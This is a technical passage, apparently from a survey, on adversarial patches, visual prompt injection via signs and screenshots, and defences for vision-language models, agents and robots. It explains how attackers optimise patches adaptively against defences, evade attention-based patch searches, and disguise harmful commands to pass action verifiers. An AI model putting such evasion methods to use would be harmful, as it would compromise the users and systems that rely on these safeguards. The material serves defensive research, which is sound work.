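Some readers will object that these attacks are prompt injection and have little to do with adversarial images. *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (Schneier on Security) classifies CHAI as prompt injection, UC Santa Cruz (2026) presents it as prompt injection in the physical world, and Burbano and colleagues themselves classify attacks with visual text the same way.

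But the attacker is in the same position whether they use a pattern or words. Someone with a poster or a posted picture controls one region of the image and reaches the model through the same camera or screenshot. A defender who considers only one kind of attack leaves the model open to the other. The label also fits some of the results badly. The sign on the civilian car gave no instruction, only a false statement that the model repeated in its answer, just as an optimised patch might make a model report a stop sign that isn't there.

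The objection is right that readable text and optimised patterns work through different mechanisms. A sign that works on GPT-4o is no evidence that a pattern optimised on another model would work on it too, and training a model to ignore written commands might not protect it against such a pattern. But the two kinds of attack overlap. Burbano and colleagues optimised the colours of their signs, and Bailey and colleagues found fragments of readable words in their patches when the patches had to work at any position in the image.

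## Tests of defences

A defence against adversarial sub-images can change the picture before the VLM receives it, change the model itself, or check the model's output. The measured protection depends heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence when making the patch.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The simplest test is to take patches that work on an unprotected model, switch the defence on and count how many still work. This overstates the protection, because optimised patches are fragile. For example, rearranging the desktop icons would have seemed a perfect defence against the patterns that Aichberger and colleagues optimised for a single screenshot, but not against those they optimised for twelve.

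An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the optimisation. If D is the defence's processing of the picture and t stands for its random choices, the objective becomes

maximise over p: E over t of [ log P(y* | Dₜ(x′), q) ]

A defence can be tested by optimising new patches against it, using Athalye and colleagues' averaging method with the defence in place of rotations and camera noise. A test that reuses old patches measures only whether they transfer to a system the attacker never saw. Tests of detectors have the same problem. Aichberger and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

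### Random masking and a vote

Sun, Wang and colleagues built SmoothVLM, a defence that relies on this fragility (*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, 2024). They tested it on 300 pictures with white-box patches, all of which had succeeded against the unprotected model. Some patches were optimised to imitate the visual tokens of another picture, and others to produce the target text directly. An attack counted as successful if a language model classified the answer as synonymous with the attacker's target, a looser standard than requiring the exact output.

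The researchers first altered random pixels inside the patch. Blacking out enough of them cut the attack's success rate to about 5 per cent and worked better than swapping or replacing colours. A defender doesn't know where the patch is, so SmoothVLM blacks out random pixels across the whole picture. It makes N copies with different pixels missing and runs the VLM on each. A judge model then sorts the answers into those that match the attacker's target and those that don't, and the system returns an answer from the larger group.

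If each copy resists the attack with probability α, the vote resists it with probability

P = Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives 99.4 per cent, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15 per cent. Voting therefore helps when most masked copies resist the patch and makes matters worse when most do not.

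SmoothVLM reduced attack success to between 0 and 5 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. With ten copies, it took less than a minute per picture, including the judge's work. Its effect on normal accuracy is less clear, because Sun and colleagues don't report accuracy on standard sets of questions with and without the defence. They do report that 67.3 to 95.0 per cent of the original picture's meaning survived, according to a language model that compared the answers. Losing a fifth of the pixels, the largest share they tried, would probably harm small print in a screenshot more than a photograph of a dog.

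The judge also compares each answer with the attacker's target text, which a real defender would not have. A practical version would have to compare the answers with one another.

Sun and colleagues let the attacker adapt to SmoothVLM by averaging over random masks, and the attack almost always failed. But the optimisation, which ran for 8,000 steps or about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, never reached the loss that a successful attack needs. The researchers argue that proper averaging would take at least ten times as long, making the attack impractical. Bailey and colleagues, however, allowed up to 12 hours for each of their pictures. The test therefore shows that adapting to SmoothVLM takes a lot of computation, but not that it is impossible.

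The SmoothVLM paper also calls its defence certifiable, but the formula assumes that masking a certain share of a patch's pixels breaks the attack. The paper measured this on patches made for the study, and a patch that withstands more masking could violate the assumption.

### A guarantee for image classifiers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position and however much the attacker knows. *PatchCleanser* achieves this for classifiers with two rounds of masking. The defender needs an upper estimate of the patch's size and a set of masks positioned so that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies.

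In a hypothetical example, a strip of six pixels shows a dog, and a patch can be at most two pixels wide. Five two-pixel masks cover every position the patch could take. The attacker puts the patch on pixels 5 and 6 and designs it to make the classifier answer "cat" in most cases, but "fox" when a mask hides pixels 1 and 2.

| First mask | First label | Labels after adding each of the five masks again | Decision |
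|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1–2 | fox | "dog" when the second mask hides pixels 5–6, otherwise "fox" | Discard "fox" |
| Pixels 2–3, 3–4 or 4–5 | cat | No check, because "cat" is the majority label | None yet |
| Pixels 5–6 | dog | "dog" all five times | Return "dog" |

If all the first labels agree, the procedure returns that label at once. Otherwise, it checks each minority label with a second mask and accepts the label only if all the second labels match it.

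The attacker can't make all the first-round predictions agree on a wrong label, because the mask over the patch restores "dog". A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and breaks the agreement. If "dog" is in the minority, it always passes. The procedure returns the majority label only when no minority label passes, so that label must be "dog".

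The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Checking this requires knowing the correct label, so the method can certify a share of a test set but not a new photograph. On ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes, the defended classifier labelled 83.9 per cent of clean pictures correctly. For 62.1 per cent of the pictures, the proof guaranteed the correct label against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. Earlier certified defences had labelled only about 55 per cent of clean pictures correctly.

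Using fewer masks saves time but requires larger ones. In each direction, a mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, where p is the patch's width and s the distance between neighbouring masks. For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 picture, six mask positions along each side give 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. The first round takes 36 runs of the classifier, and both rounds together take almost 1,300 in the worst case. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but a VLM that takes a second per answer would need more than 20 minutes.

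### Why a sentence is harder to certify

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels. A VLM's free-form answers are harder, because the proof depends on deciding whether two outputs agree. "A dog on a lawn" and "a brown dog outdoors" differ in wording and detail. A language model could judge whether they mean the same thing, but the guarantee would then depend on that model's judgement. Similarity also doesn't divide answers into clear groups, because one answer may resemble a second, and the second a third, even though the first and third differ.

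The masks create another difficulty, because the correct answer may differ from mask to mask even without an attack. A classifier can often recognise a dog with part of the picture hidden, but a good caption should change when a mask hides the frisbee in the dog's mouth. The correct answer can also change when a mask covers the line of text a user is asking about.

Restricting the output would help. A driving model that chooses one of five actions is in effect a classifier, so two-round masking could in principle protect it. But a mask large enough to hide a poster can also hide a distant pedestrian, in which case the action that is correct for the masked image is wrong for the actual scene.

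*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends another kind of guarantee from classifiers to VLMs. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and combines the outputs. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee covers every change to the picture up to a certain Euclidean length. This suits faint adversarial noise better than patches, because an unrestricted patch usually changes the picture by a much greater length.

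### Finding the patch and removing it

Other defences offer no guarantee. Some use ordinary image processing to try to disrupt the pattern. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of robot models in which blurring and JPEG compression gave only limited protection. Ai and colleagues report that random rotation weakened their query-based patches only slightly. If the attacker can query the protected system, such an attack adapts automatically, because the system's answers already reflect the defence. According to *VALD* (2026), which proposes a detector for attacked pictures, M-Attack's random cropping also makes its full-image noise robust to common defences.

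Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tried to protect OpenVLA, the robot model that Lu and colleagues had also attacked, by locating the patch. Their method looks for regions that hold the model's attention over time, after discounting places where the robot's own arm should appear. It then tries nine edits, such as blurring a region or filling it in from its surroundings, on up to five of these regions. An edit qualifies only if it reduces attention to the region and a different kind of edit leaves the model attending to the rest of the scene in much the same way. The search runs every 20 control steps, and the robot keeps the chosen edit between searches as long as it remains valid.

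The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed its task.

| Picture | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Plain grey square | 67.9 | 59.2 |
| Optimised patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| Patch optimised to distort movements | 0 | 52.9 |
| Patch optimised to disrupt the direction of movement | 8.8 | 38.3 |
| Patch made with Lu and colleagues' method | 0 | 54.6 |

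The shuffled patch served as a control, which several other robot and driving tests lack. It had the same colours as the first optimised patch and appeared in the same places, but did no measurable harm. The undefended robot therefore failed because of the optimised patch's pattern, not because a strange square was present.

The defence has greater drawbacks than the first row indicates. On the longest tasks, the success rate without a patch fell from 50 to 30 per cent. Each of these figures comes from only 20 attempts, but the grey and shuffled squares led to a drop of 25 points on the same tasks, with 60 attempts each. The average time per control step roughly doubled, from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most of the extra time comes from the full searches, which take nearly six seconds each, too long for a robot that has to react to moving objects.

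Zhu and colleagues also state that the defended robot succeeded on 95 per cent of tasks, but they counted a task as a success if at least one of six attempts worked. On another robot model, NORA, the defence raised the success rate under attack from 37.1 to only 40.1 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent without an attack.

The tests used only patches made in advance and not adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker could penalise attention to the patch while optimising it, so that the defence's search fails to find it. This may be feasible, since Lovisotto and colleagues found patches that made a classifier fail while its last attention map hardly changed.

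### Retraining or adjusting the model

Adversarial training teaches the model to give the right answer on attacked pictures. With θ for the weights, the objective is

minimise over θ: average over x of [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ], with every |δ| ≤ ε

The inner part of adversarial training finds the most harmful permitted noise, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, notes that this training takes a lot of computation and may not protect against every type of attack. An encoder that withstands faint noise across the whole image may not withstand an unrestricted change to one part of it.

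*Double Visual Defense* (2025) compares LLaVA models built on differently trained encoders. With two earlier robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE, LLaVA became much worse at visual reasoning on clean pictures and more often described things that weren't there. For the paper's own models, attacked pictures were used both to train the encoder and to teach the VLM to follow instructions. These models performed close to ordinary LLaVA on clean pictures.

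The comparison also shows a problem with attack success rates. If every failure to produce the attacker's string counts as a successful defence, a model that ignores the picture gets a perfect score. Tests of defences therefore also need to measure whether the model's answers are useful.

A white-box attack on a retrained encoder is adaptive if the attacker computes it using the new weights. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a version of this retraining for patches, which trains a robot's encoder to produce similar vectors for an image with and without a patch.

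Horiba and colleagues altered the robot model's internal vectors without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such vectors into many separate features, and found one feature that grew stronger when a patch was present. A simple detector monitors the model, and when it flags a patch, the method subtracts part of that feature.

The detector caught 82 to 85 per cent of the attacked steps and raised false alarms on less than 1 per cent of clean ones. The repair worked less well, raising success on the model π0.5 from 26.0 to 32.4 per cent when a patch appeared ten times during a task. The other three gains were between 1.0 and 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance with 500 attempts per figure. Even with perfect detection, success under the ten-patch attack was only 29.2 per cent, so better detection alone wouldn't solve the problem. On clean pictures,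 the success rate of the other model, SmolVLA, fell from 41.4 to 36.6 per cent.

The patches were not designed to evade this defence, and Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work. The results suggest using the detector to stop the robot instead of repairing its vectors. But anyone with a patch could then keep the robot from working, and *PatchCleanser* raises the same objection to defences that only raise an alert.

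### Checking the action without the picture

For computer agents, Aichberger and colleagues proposed but did not test a verifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's next actions. Altered pixels can't affect it directly because it doesn't receive the screenshot. If the user asks for a summary of recent posts and the VLM writes a command that fills the computer's memory, the verifier could block the command, whatever caused it.

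The verifier would have trouble detecting attacks whose actions fit the request. Seip and Hein's altered product picture makes an agent buy one product instead of another, and a verifier that can't see the screen can infer little from the coordinates of a click. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' *AgentHijack* tests, every harmless request required a terminal, so opening one would not look suspicious. The verifier also can't detect a false summary without seeing the posts.

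An attacker who can control the model's exact output could also adapt to the verifier, because the verifier reads text that the attacker has chosen. The attacker could disguise a harmful command as a normal step, or add a comment that justifies the command. Passing only the parsed action to the verifier would remove the comment but not the disguised command. A fair test would optimise patches against the agent and verifier together and count how many legitimate actions the verifier blocks.

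NVIDIA recommends cleaning up a model's output before other software acts on it, but again reports no tests of this. A traffic system that accepts only "stop" and "go" would reject the answer "eject", but it would still accept a false "go".

In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) rephrase the user's question, split it into simpler questions and combine the answers. They report that this made several VLMs more robust to various adversarial perturbations, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed competitive. Rephrasing would probably help less against a universal patch that works across many prompts.

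### Full-image noise and readable text

Defences that mask or remove a region work only if the attack is confined to that region. If noise covers the whole picture, a small mask can't remove all of it. The table compares how the defences handle noise across the whole picture and readable text. Some entries are expectations based on how the defence works, not test results.

| Defence | Did the attacker adapt? | Full-image perturbations | Readable text |
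|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothVLM | Yes, with little computation | Still vulnerable, according to Sun and colleagues | Probably little help, since large letters survive the loss of scattered pixels |
| Two-round masking in *PatchCleanser* | The proof covers every attacker | No guarantee | Guaranteed for classifiers if one mask covers the text |
| Zhu and colleagues' search for the patch | No | Unlikely to help | Not tested |
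| Horiba and colleagues' feature suppression | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Encoders trained on attacked pictures | Yes, if the attack uses the new weights | The usual purpose | Unlikely to help |
| Verifier without the picture | No test | Could block actions that don't fit the request | Could block actions that don't fit the request |

A robust encoder is unlikely to stop a readable sign, because the sign works when the encoder represents it correctly. Horiba and colleagues instead describe a defence called Dyslexify, which switches off the attention heads in CLIP that carry information about written words into the encoder's summary of the picture. This makes CLIP harder to mislead with text and requires no retraining. It suits a system that only has to recognise objects, but an agent that works from screenshots needs to read.
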